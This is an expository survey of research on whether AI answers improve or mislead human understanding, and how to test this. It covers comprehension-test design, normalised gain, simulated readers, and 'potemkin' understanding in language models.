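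All the students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Balepur and colleagues explain that two effects cancelled out, because the agent users started from better code but understood it less. When they adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent users scored lower.

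That adjustment may exaggerate the harm. Almost all the agent users produced a good first version, whatever their ability. Chatbot users had to write their own, so those with an equally good first version were probably stronger programmers to begin with. The researchers also controlled for scores on a background quiz, but its 12 multiple-choice questions measure programming skill only roughly. The comprehension result doesn't depend on this adjustment and is much more reliable.

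Scores also varied with how students used the agent. The seven who accepted its edits file by file answered 78% of the quiz correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically by sending the next prompt. These groups were small, and the students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on the background quiz. Their average was still below the chatbot group's.

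### Whether readers can tell that they have understood

The finding about helicopters by the psychologist Frank Keil, mentioned earlier, is an example of the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and they usually notice only when they try to write out an explanation. Someone who reads a fluent explanation from an AI may never have to write their own, so they may not notice what they don't understand.

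Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of understanding in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. They had 277 people talk to Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle or how black holes form. One version of the model had instructions only to explain, while the other had detailed instructions to check what the person understood and adapt to it.

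People rated their own comprehension at 2.4 out of 5 on average before the conversation with the plain version and at 3.7 afterwards. They then took a test with 14 questions on the topic and five on applying it, such as deciding how to act in a given situation. The table gives the results for the plain version.

| Topic | Felt comprehension afterwards (1–5) | Comprehension questions correct | Application questions correct |
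|---|---|---|---|
| Quarto | 3.8 | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Sleep cycle | 3.9 | 75.7% | 65.1% |
| Black holes | 3.5 | 76.2% | 76.4% |

People felt least sure about black holes but did best on the questions about them. They may have had an illusion of understanding the more familiar subjects, or the questions about black holes may have been easier.

It is also unclear how much people learned. Fichtel and colleagues tested them only after the conversation, because an earlier test might have taught them what to look for, and did not include a group that learned without an AI. Confidence rose from 2.4 to 3.7, but there are no earlier test scores to show whether knowledge rose with it.

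The comparison between the two versions is easier to interpret. People noticed that the second version was more responsive, rating its responsiveness 4.1, against 3.7 for the plain one. But their comprehension scores were nearly the same, at 74.6% and 75.1%, so a user's impression that an AI explains well is weak evidence that it does. Scores varied more with the responsive version, so it may have helped some people and hindered others. People who did more of the explaining themselves also tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, and people who already understood the topic would have found it easier to explain.

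*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

The coding study found no such illusion. The agent users said they understood their code less well than the chatbot users did, and across all the students, those who felt they understood more tended to score higher on the quiz. The students still preferred the agent. The illusion may have been absent because students who watch an agent write a program know they didn't write it, whereas someone who follows a clear explanation of black holes gets no similar warning. If so, self-ratings would be least reliable for the kind of explanatory answer that is hardest to grade in other ways.

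### Where AI help improved learning

Other randomised studies have found that AI helps people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools trials with students in fields such as medicine and nursing. In 12 studies with 955 participants, students who used personalised learning aids built on language models scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than control groups on tests of theoretical knowledge. That is a large improvement for a study aid, enough to move an average student up to about the 70th percentile.

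However, the results varied widely between studies, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.13 to 0.94, but the interval for the effect in a new setting runs from −0.81 to 1.88. That implies roughly a one in five chance that the next such tool would make students do worse.

Four large meta-analyses from 2025 also associate language model use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, according to *The calculator analogy*. One of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy.

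These findings may be compatible with the ones about shallow knowledge, because the studies compare different things. In the experiment in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, people watched an educational video with an AI-generated summary, an AI-generated mind map, or neither. Each aid improved scores on an immediate test. But these learners had the aid as well as the video, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants had a summary instead of the websites. A summary can help someone organise material they are also studying and still be a poor replacement for that material. It is also easier to outperform a control group with no study aid than one searching the web.

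The tools also have different purposes. A personalised learning aid is meant to help students learn, and its users usually expect a test. The coding agent was meant to finish the program, and only 16% of the students expected to have to extend their code later. Small changes in how an AI explains things may also matter. Fichtel and colleagues cite an experiment, also by Danry and colleagues, in which people benefited more when the AI asked them critical questions than when it stated facts.

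AI conversations can also correct false beliefs. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories by responding to each person's reasons for believing them. They also describe a fact-checking experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which AI support significantly improved the accuracy of paid online workers. The improvement was clearest when the AI gave its explanation in ordinary prose, and it brought the workers close to the level of journalists.

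The conspiracy study contrasts with the screening answer, which doesn't address how its reader is likely to interpret a survival rate. A chatbot that first asked what she thought the 90% meant could correct her particular mistake, but only if it were trying to. The opinion half of Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that an AI can move people towards either side of an argument, and a persuasive conversation could entrench a false belief as easily as remove one.

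### How much comes from the answer and how much from its use

Two of these experiments come close to separating the effect of an answer's content from the effect of how people use it. Wu and colleagues kept every factual answer correct, but readers still made mistakes. Melumad and Yun's second experiment gave both groups the same results, but one group still learned less. The coding study and the Oxford trial are consistent with these findings.

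Much of the loss in these experiments came from how people and systems worked together. That doesn't make it the users' fault, because designers decide whether an agent's edits go through automatically, whether a chatbot asks about missing symptoms, and whether a summary replaces its sources or appears beside them.

But these experiments can't show that misleading content matters less than careless use, because none of them varied whether true statements were misleading. The correct answers in Wu and colleagues' study mostly dealt with single facts, which leave little room for omission or false emphasis. A reader who ignores a correct answer about the Olympics is no worse off than before she asked, whereas the first screening answer may leave even a careful reader worse off because it omits the death counts.

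The missing experiment would apply the test for misleading omissions described earlier to two groups of readers, giving one the original screening answer and the other the corrected version. Since every statement in both answers would be true, the difference between the groups' estimates of the benefit would measure how much the original answer's content misled its readers. The errors among readers of the corrected version would measure misunderstanding from all other causes.

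## How to build a test of the reader's understanding

To run the missing experiment on the screening answer, an evaluator could ask both groups of readers a single question, how many deaths the test prevents, because we already know which mistake to look for. On a new topic, she would have to find the likely mistakes first. She would also need several kinds of question, since readers can repeat a fact without knowing what follows from it. She could proceed like this:

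1. Map the structure of the topic with experts.
2. List the false conclusions that a reader might draw.
3. Write recall questions, transfer questions, and questions whose wrong options are the false conclusions from the second step.
4. Assign readers at random to different versions of the answer.
5. Test them before reading, straight afterwards without the text in front of them, and again some weeks later. Each time, record how confident they are.
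6. Score each kind of question separately, and count the readers who moved to a predicted false conclusion.

### Finding the likely mistakes

For the first step, two or more experts can each draw a graph of causes, like the one with four arrows for the screening question. They should work separately and then compare graphs, since each may leave something out. The test needs at least one question for each arrow and each important condition, such as the backup switch for the home battery.

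Experts may miss some likely mistakes at the second step. Physics teachers have dealt with this problem by using concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options reflect beliefs that learners actually hold. According to *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016), developers usually ask experts which concepts are central, then interview students to find common preconceptions and the words students use for them.

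*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents one of the most widely used inventories, which tests whether students understand Newton's account of force and motion. A table in the paper links 28 misconceptions, such as "heavier objects fall faster", to the answer options that suggest a student holds them. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by how poorly their own students did. Students in regular physics classes at Arizona high schools averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it, while guessing would give 20%.

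Hestenes and colleagues argue that wrong answers on the inventory are more informative than right ones, because a wrong answer points to a particular belief. They also warn against giving much weight to any one question, because students with the wrong theory sometimes pick the right option. The reason for a choice may also not be obvious. On one question, they learned only from interviews that students who chose certain options believed that only active agents, usually living things, exert forces.

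An evaluator of AI answers can do this on a small scale by showing an answer to ten people like its intended readers, asking what they conclude and why, and turning their mistakes into wrong options for the test, in the readers' own words. If one reader in five makes a certain mistake, ten interviews have an 89% chance of finding it. A language model could suggest more mistakes, as in Yi's work on predicting readers' conclusions, but interviews show which ones people really make.

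### Four kinds of question

In 1956, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues sorted educational goals into six levels, from lowest to highest: knowledge (recalling facts), comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) uses the lowest two to measure what readers learn from science news. For each research paper, a model writes six questions from the abstract. Four are about facts the abstract states, and two require the reader to infer something from those facts. All six include an "I do not know" option. Because the abstract must contain or imply every correct answer, these questions can't reveal a mistake that the abstract encourages.

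Doctors and nurses check understanding with a technique called teach-back. After explaining how to take a new medicine, for example, a nurse asks the patient to explain it back in his own words, and goes over it again if he gets something wrong. The patient can't reach the right answer by eliminating options, and he may reveal a mistake that nobody predicted. The drawback for an evaluator is that someone has to grade the explanations.

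Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use prediction tests. They might show people an explanation of how a model approves loans, then describe new applicants and ask what the model will decide. If they predict no better than people who never saw the explanation, it did not teach them how the model behaves, even if they found it clear.

Here is one question of each kind for the screening example, in the order readers should see them.

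1. **Teach-back.** A friend is deciding whether to have the test. Explain to her what it would do for her, and why five-year survival is higher with screening.
2. **Recall.** What is five-year survival with screening? (60%, 75%, 90%, 95%, I don't know)
3. **Concept inventory.** If 1,000 people have screening over ten years, how many fewer of them will die of the disease? (1, 12, 200, 300, I don't know)
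4. **Prediction.** A new version of the test finds the same dangerous cases at the same stage, but 60 harmless cases per 1,000 people where the old one found 30. What will happen to five-year survival and to deaths? (Survival rises and deaths fall; survival rises and deaths stay the same; both stay the same; I don't know)

In the third question, each wrong number comes from a different mistake. Two come from the misreadings of the survival rates described earlier. A reader who thinks screening saves 30% of everyone would choose 300, and one who thinks it saves 30% of the people it diagnoses would choose 12. A reader who takes "cuts deaths by 20%" to mean that 20 people in every 100 avoid dying would choose 200. The original answer never gives the death counts, so someone who read it carefully should choose "I don't know".

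In the fourth, survival rises to 66 out of 70, or 94%, and deaths stay the same. The question has to cover both survival and deaths, because someone who believes that finding more disease saves more lives would also expect survival to rise.

The teach-back question comes first because the later questions mention deaths and harmless cases, which readers of the original answer might not have thought about on their own. For the same reason, readers should not be able to go back to earlier questions.

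### Scoring with normalised gain

Suppose that a test has equal numbers of recall questions and structure questions, which here means the third and fourth kinds. Readers of the original screening answer score 40% on both before reading. Afterwards, they score 70% on recall and 34% on structure. A common way to score such changes is normalised gain, the change divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

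g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

The gain is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, on recall and −0.06/0.60, or −0.1, on structure. If the evaluator pooled all the questions, she would see scores rise from 40% to 52%, a gain of 0.2, and might conclude that the answer had modestly improved readers' understanding.

The physicist Richard Hake popularised this measure in his 1998 survey, *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, which covered 62 physics courses and 6,542 students. The average gain was 0.23 in courses that relied on lectures and 0.48 in courses where students worked through problems and discussed them. Hake favoured the measure partly because it had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much students knew at the start. Raw improvement had a correlation of −0.49 with starting knowledge, because students who start with high scores have less room to improve. Hake acknowledged that his way of collecting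 data probably favoured outstanding courses.

Later researchers have questioned whether the measure is independent of prior knowledge. Nissen and colleagues analysed scores from 4,551 students and found that the measure favours groups with high starting scores. For example, a group that goes from 20% to 30% has a gain of 0.125, while a group that goes from 80% to 90% has a gain of 0.5, although both improved by ten percentage points.

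Losses are a particular problem when testing misleading answers, because these answers can lower readers' scores. A reader who drops from 90% to 80% has a gain of −1, but one who drops from 40% to 30% has a gain of about −0.17. Marx and Cummings proposed dividing a loss by the largest possible loss. With this correction, the two gains become −0.11 and −0.25, and the screening readers' result on structure becomes −0.06/0.40, or −0.15.

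Researchers also calculate the average gain in two ways, and often don't say which they used, according to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers. Suppose one reader's score rises from 0% to 50% and another's stays at 80%. The gain calculated from their average scores is 0.42, but the average of their separate gains is 0.25. The difference is usually small in large groups.

### Counting readers who were misled

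Normalised gain can't show which wrong answers readers chose. Suppose 100 people answer the question about deaths before and after reading the original screening answer. The predicted false conclusion is that screening saves 300 in 1,000. "Other" includes "I don't know" and the remaining wrong options.

| Before reading | Correct afterwards | Predicted false conclusion afterwards | Other afterwards | Total |
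|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| Predicted false conclusion | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Other | 8 | 32 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 54 | 12 | 100 |

The misled share is the proportion of readers who adopted the predicted false conclusion, out of those who did not already hold it. Here it is (14 + 32)/90, or 51%, although the share of correct answers fell by only six percentage points.

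The average hides this change for two reasons. Sixteen readers lost the right answer, but ten others gained it, offsetting most of the loss. Also, 32 of the 46 misled readers had not answered correctly before. They went from "I don't know" or a different wrong option to a definite false belief, so they scored zero both times.

Confidence ratings make the count more informative. A reader who picks 300 and is 25% sure is probably guessing and might look the figure up before deciding, while one who is 90% sure has less reason to check. The later test also matters, because a reader might remember the striking 90% survival rate for months after forgetting a caveat she understood on the day.

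### Models as stand-in readers

Testing people is expensive when the effects are modest. An evaluator needs about 290 readers for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when one answer misleads 30% of readers and another misleads 20%. Comparing ten AI systems on 50 questions would take 145,000 readings. Using models as readers would cost far less. A model can also read both versions of an answer in separate sessions without the first reading affecting the second, which no person can do.

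However, a model used in place of a human reader may be able to answer the test questions from its training alone. A strong model's training probably covered why survival rates exaggerate the benefits of screening, so it would interpret the screening answer as an epidemiologist would and not be misled. An evaluator who relied on the model's results could wrongly conclude that the answer was harmless.

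Soós and colleagues had this problem when they simulated student readers. Models that answered the questions directly were far too accurate and never chose "I do not know", and telling them to act like particular kinds of student made little difference. In the final version, the model reads the article, writes a short note of what a reader might remember, and uses only that note to give a probability for each option, including "I do not know". The program then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities.

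After reading news articles, the simulator and the students differed on average by about 10 percentage points in their share of correct answers and about one point in their share of "I do not know" answers. Before reading, the differences were 15 and 19 points, because the model still used knowledge the students lacked. That extra knowledge would make an article seem to teach less than it does. Soós and colleagues had tuned the simulator on the same students' answers, so some agreement was expected. Stronger evidence comes from a second study, in which people learned more from articles the simulator had selected than from those of a strong baseline. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator to compare articles and having people make the final check.

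Simulated readers also need to make the same mistakes as human ones. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared Llama and Qwen models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When the models were wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three wrong options. But the probabilities the larger models gave to the wrong options correlated only moderately (0.28 to 0.37) with how often students chose them. When small models erred, they resembled students about as closely as large ones did. They also erred more often, so a weaker model may be a more useful stand-in. Models can also misread a sentence differently from people. For example, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek read generic statements about research more broadly than laypeople did.

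### Keeping a model's prior knowledge out of its answers

An evaluator can limit the effect of prior knowledge by first testing the model without the text, and by changing names and figures so that the model can't recall them. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method to test whether a true statement can lead a model away from an answer it already knows. Some questions ask for a US state's minimum wage on a particular date. The model is then given a true statement of that state's minimum wage a year later, or of another state's on the same date. The figure in the statement, called the lure, is one of the wrong options.

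Six open-weight models chose the lure on 29.26% of the questions they had answered correctly without the statement. They kept the right answer on 56.84% and said they didn't have enough information on 12.17%. The 29.26% is the misled share among readers who started with the right answer. In the invented table, that share is 14 out of 40, or 35%. This measure leaves out readers who didn't know the answer to begin with, who are the majority in that table and probably among people who consult an AI.

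The 29% also depends heavily on one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the lure 73% of the time. The other five averaged 20.55%. Some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. When Wang and colleagues counted an answer as known only if the model gave it with the options in three different orders, the rate on a subset of 200 questions fell from about 28% to 18%. A test for human readers could guard against lucky guesses by asking about each important belief twice, in different words.

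Telling a model to use only the text reduces its reliance on prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to answer only from statements that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. The misleading statement did not contain the right answer, so correct answers had to come from prior knowledge or luck. The share of correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. But the share choosing the lure also fell, from 29% to 15%, and abstentions rose to 78%. The instruction had made the models more cautious, perhaps more so than human readers would be. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the correct, misled and abstaining shares together.

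MisleadQA tests how models use the information they receive, and the researchers did not compare the models with human readers. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. When they received the correct statement as well as the out-of-scope one, they chose the lure less than 1% of the time. This suggests that adding the missing information may correct a misleading answer, but in this test the added statement gave the answer outright.

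### Grading a report by what it lets a model predict

In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran a prediction test with a model as the reader. The paper mainly sorts the requests people make of AI systems into a detailed hierarchy. To find out whether the hierarchy was useful, they had GPT-5.4 Mini write a report of about 1,000 words on an older model's strengths and weaknesses, based on its average scores for different groups of requests. A good report should let its reader predict where the older model did well, so they then had a model use the report to predict the older model's scores on 64 individual requests.

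For Llama-2 7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.45 with a report based on the new hierarchy and 0.36 with one based on an earlier tool. For Gemma 7B, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.19, respectively. The typical size of the prediction errors hardly differed between the two reports for either model.

The approach suits reports meant to help people anticipate what a system will do, because the grader needs no list of vital facts. But the experiment was small and didn't include predictions made without a report for comparison, so some of the correlation may come from the reader model's own ability to predict which requests are hard. The report also summarised the same 64 scores that the reader model predicted, so predicting scores on new requests would be closer to a transfer question.

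### Threats to the test

Test questions can give readers clues. Asking about deaths before they read the AI's answer prompts them to look for death counts, and may even alert them that the counts are missing. To check for this effect, the evaluator can give the first test to a random half of the readers and compare the two halves' results after reading. She should also try the questions on people who haven't read the answer. If they often pick the correct option without knowing the topic, the wording probably gives it away.

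Readers with different prior knowledge may react to the same answer in opposite ways, so an average can mislead. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, studied 4,409 physics students at one university, where better-prepared students tended to take the course in spring. Neither normalised gain nor another common measure removed the resulting swings in test scores. The researchers recommend plotting scores after the course against scores before it. A similar plot for the screening answer might show that the answer misleads people with little medical knowledge and has no effect on epidemiologists.

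Some readers also won't return for the later test. PhysPort notes that when weak students drop out of a course, the remaining scores make the course look more effective than it was. Comparing only people who took both tests avoids part of this error, but readers who gave up because the answer confused them will still be missing.

Developers may also train a system to do well on the questions. Soós and colleagues use their simulator's scores to choose articles for training, which could favour articles that answer six particular questions over ones that explain the research well. They say that the score measures comprehension of a fixed set of questions, not scientific understanding in general. An evaluator can keep her questions secret and regularly write new ones from the same map of the topic. Similarly, Hestenes's co-authors avoided teaching to the physics inventory in their own classes,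 and PhysPort lets only verified educators download its tool for scoring the inventory.

Some readers understand an answer but disagree with it. Someone who knows all the figures can still reasonably want to be screened, so the evaluator shouldn't mark the decision as right or wrong. Another reader may understand the death counts but not believe them. To separate misunderstanding from distrust, the evaluator can ask "According to the answer, how many deaths does screening prevent?" and then "How many do you think it prevents?" Wu and colleagues did something similar when they asked readers which side the AI supported.

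### Whether the test measures the reader or the answer

A reader's score on such a test depends on their intelligence, attention and background as well as on the answer's quality. But if the evaluator assigns readers to answers at random, these traits will be about equally common in each group. Suppose 51% of those who read the original screening answer move to the predicted false conclusion, compared with 10% of those who read the corrected version. Differences between readers can't explain the 41-point gap unless chance put very different people in the two groups. About 20 readers per answer would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

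The evaluator can further reduce the role of chance by showing each reader several versions, each on different topics. Soós and colleagues divided 30 students into three groups and 30 research topics into three blocks. Each group read one block as news articles, one as abstracts and one as social media posts, and across the groups every block appeared in all three formats. An able student therefore raised the scores of all three formats. News articles and abstracts produced similar gains, and the posts produced much smaller ones.

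Even with random assignment, a test measures an answer's effect only on the group of people who take it. The 30 students all studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and people without that background might have found the abstracts much harder than the news. An evaluator who wants to know how patients will interpret an answer has to recruit people like those patients.

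## Testing whether the model itself understands

An evaluator can ask the model that produced the screening answer the same questions she wrote for its readers. But the same score would be weaker evidence of understanding for the model than for a reader, because tests of understanding rely on what we know about how people learn.

If someone correctly explains what a haiku is, they have probably read a few and counted the syllables. People can memorise an explanation they don't understand, but this takes effort and they soon forget it. A language model's training includes many explanations, so it may produce a good one even if it can do nothing else with the concept.

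Suppose half the students in a class understand a concept, and 95% of them can define it, compared with 10% of the other students. A student who gives a correct definition then has a 90% chance of understanding the concept. Now suppose a model understands half the concepts on a list, and can define 95% of those and 90% of the rest. A correct definition then raises the chance that the model understands the concept only from 50% to 51%.

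### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem formally. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that takes any relevant text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h contains the interpretations that people hold, both right and wrong, and is small because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways.

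A keystone is a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misreading. If someone's interpretation belongs to F_h and they answer every question correctly, their interpretation must be the correct one, f*.

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. In Mancoridis and colleagues' example, someone believes the pattern is 5-8-5, so all his haikus are wrong in the same way. Suppose the only other mistake people make is to think that any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner then needs to ask only whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. People with either misconception would say yes, so anyone who says no has the correct interpretation.

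Suppose a model classifies every poem correctly, except that it accepts 5-6-5 poems that mention rain. It rejects the 5-8-5 poem, so it passes the test. No examiner would think to ask about a 5-6-5 poem that mentions rain, because people don't make that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the fake villages. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly without having f*.

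Keystones written for people are valid tests of models if every interpretation that models can have (the set F_l) is one that people can also have (the set F_h). If models misread concepts in ways that people don't, a high score on a medical exam still predicts high scores on similar exams, but it may not predict how well the model will advise a patient.

### From defining a concept to using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, or in 211 of 224 cases. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

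- **Classifying:** decide whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- **Generating:** write an example under extra constraints, such as including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a section missing.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the models got wrong. For classification, the researchers doubled that share because random guessing would get half wrong, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

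| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

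Some of the errors may not come from misunderstanding the concept. Many people know what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write 14 lines of iambic pentameter. A model could also generate a bad example because it missed one of the extra constraints. For the psychological biases, models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority label counted as correct, so a model that gave the same label as the dissenting psychologist on an ambiguous post was marked wrong.

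### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they didn't give the tasks to people, so we don't know how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. This matters because potemkins are defined by comparison with people. If many students who can define slant rhyme also misclassify examples of it, the definition isn't a keystone, and a model that makes the same mistakes may misunderstand slant rhyme the way people do.

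*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection. It points out that students memorise definitions and standard exam problems without understanding them, and that the paper gives no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. It also criticises the doubling for making the rates look worse. The post's table overcorrects by halving all three columns, although only the classifying rates had been doubled. Despite these objections, the author doubts people would do as badly as the models.

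The researchers partly address the worry about memorised definitions with a further analysis, in which models had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before being tested on ten more. Adding questions to this initial test improved performance on the ten only modestly. But a model apparently had to get all ten right, which is a strict standard. A model that was right 95% of the time on each example would meet it only about 60% of the time.

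An evaluator could settle much of this by giving the same tasks to people who define the concepts correctly. Without that comparison, the results show that these models couldn't be relied on to use a concept they had defined well, but not that people never make the same kinds of mistakes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on 2026 models.

### Models that disagree with themselves

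A model that fails these tasks might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, or it might apply the concept differently each time. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether its text was an example. They doubled the share of mismatches to get an incoherence score, so a score of 1 again means chance performance.

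The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, so each contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

A related automated procedure starts with exam questions that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and then grades its own answers in a separate query. It also writes and grades a slightly wrong answer to each question, in case it approves everything. Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. On average, about 31% of grades were unexpected, which was doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

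In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model marks as correct. But it is a lower bound on answering and grading errors combined, so it can be higher than the share of wrong answers. For example, a model that got 10% of its answers wrong and independently misgraded 10% of all its answers would produce an unexpected grade 18% of the time.

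Some models with low incoherence still had high rates on this second procedure. The model o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, both worse than the 0.38 of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. The two procedures use different questions, so a model may reliably recognise its own slant rhymes and still have trouble grading answers to exam questions.

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tested models on their own explanations. It used 20 concepts from each of the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each model explained a concept, wrote questions based on its explanation, and later answered them without seeing the explanation. The five models, all from 2024, scored lower on these questions than on MMLU-Pro. The drops were generally largest where the models had done best on MMLU-Pro.

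The researchers take these drops as a sign that the models explain more than they understand. However, the two sets of questions could differ in difficulty. The correlation between the scores was also only 0.36, so unusually high scores on one test would tend to be followed by less unusual scores on the other anyway. The model also writes the answer key, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the key is wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake twice gets full marks.

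The study also tested each question in four wordings. A model's consistency score for a question is 1 − (u − 1)/4, where u is the number of different answers it gives. The averages ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on this scale tend to be high because the lowest possible score is 0.25. If no question drew more than two different answers, an average of 0.85 means Gemini changed its answer on 60% of the questions.

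### Facts that a model reports but doesn't use

A model can also state a fact correctly and then fail to use it in a calculation. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested this with images and three sizes of the model Qwen3.5. In the paper's illustration, images show a room with a table, a cabinet and a television. The model's task is to say where the table is from the point of view of the cabinet, facing the television. Zhang and Lu made three separate requests for each of 160 problems:

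1. Report the starting fact, such as where the table is in the room.
2. Work out the answer after the change in viewpoint.
3. Do the same again with the correct starting fact supplied in words.

| Model size (parameters) | Starting fact correct | Of these, final answer wrong | Of these errors, corrected by supplying the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 104 of 160 | 64 (62%) | 35 of 64 |
| 9 billion | 100 of 160 | 50 (50%) | 50 of 50 |
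| 27 billion | 96 of 160 | 11 (11%) | 11 of 11 |

The largest model was no better than the smallest at reporting the starting fact, but it was far better at using it. Some correct reports may have been lucky guesses, in which case the model had no fact to use. But the largest model reported about as many facts correctly as the others, and its gap between reporting and using them was only 11%, which suggests that luck explains a small part of the other models' gaps.

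The models also solved nearly all the problems when given them in symbols instead of images. In problems about relations between objects, naming the correct value as the starting state helped in a way that including it in the prompt as irrelevant information did not. Zhang and Lu conclude that the models had the fact available but didn't give it the right role in their reasoning.

This adds another possible cause to the earlier list of reasons for a missing warning. Suppose a model doesn't warn the simvastatin patient about grapefruit juice, though when asked directly it can state that an enzyme breaks down the drug and that the juice blocks the enzyme. An evaluator might blame brevity or an incentive when the model had failed to connect the two facts. She could test for this by asking what happens when someone combines the drug and the juice, first without giving the model the two facts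 and then with them. If the model answers correctly only the second time, it could state the facts but failed to connect them without help.

Other recent studies have found similar gaps. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions that require the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. None did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. Even with the necessary knowledge supplied, the models scored between 62.7% and 94.3% at the hardest level. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised their scores by another 3 to 15 percentage points.

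*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can reason about what other people think. On one benchmark, models were 21 to 72 percentage points less accurate when they had to use a person's thoughts to reason about that person's behaviour than when they were asked about the thoughts directly. Extra context or further training closed part of the gap, but the researchers note that this doesn't prove the original models already had the necessary knowledge.

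A small gap between how often a model describes correct strategies and how often it carries them out isn't always a good result. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played sellers competing over location. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time but carried them out only once in 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini had no gap under one set of instructions, but it did each only 25.9% of the time.

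### Changed rules and linked questions

If a model understands a topic, its answers should be consistent with each other and should change correctly when the facts change. Evaluators can test whether answers change correctly by altering a rule so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. In the screening example, they could ask whether screening would still raise a country's official five-year survival rate if that rate left out everyone whose disease would never have harmed them. It wouldn't, because those harmless cases account for the whole rise. A model that had memorised "screening raises survival" would say that the rate still rises.

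The model might also fail because it overlooked the new rule. The evaluator can check by asking the model to restate the rule before answering.

She can test whether a model's answers fit together by asking questions with linked answers. If a model says that screening prevents one death per 1,000 people, it should deny that screening saves 30 people in every 100. Requiring every answer in such a group to be correct makes a test much harder. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models had the clearest advantage over most others on the FANToM benchmark, which gives credit only if a model answers all the questions of a given type correctly. The paper suggests that the other models did worse because they are less consistent.

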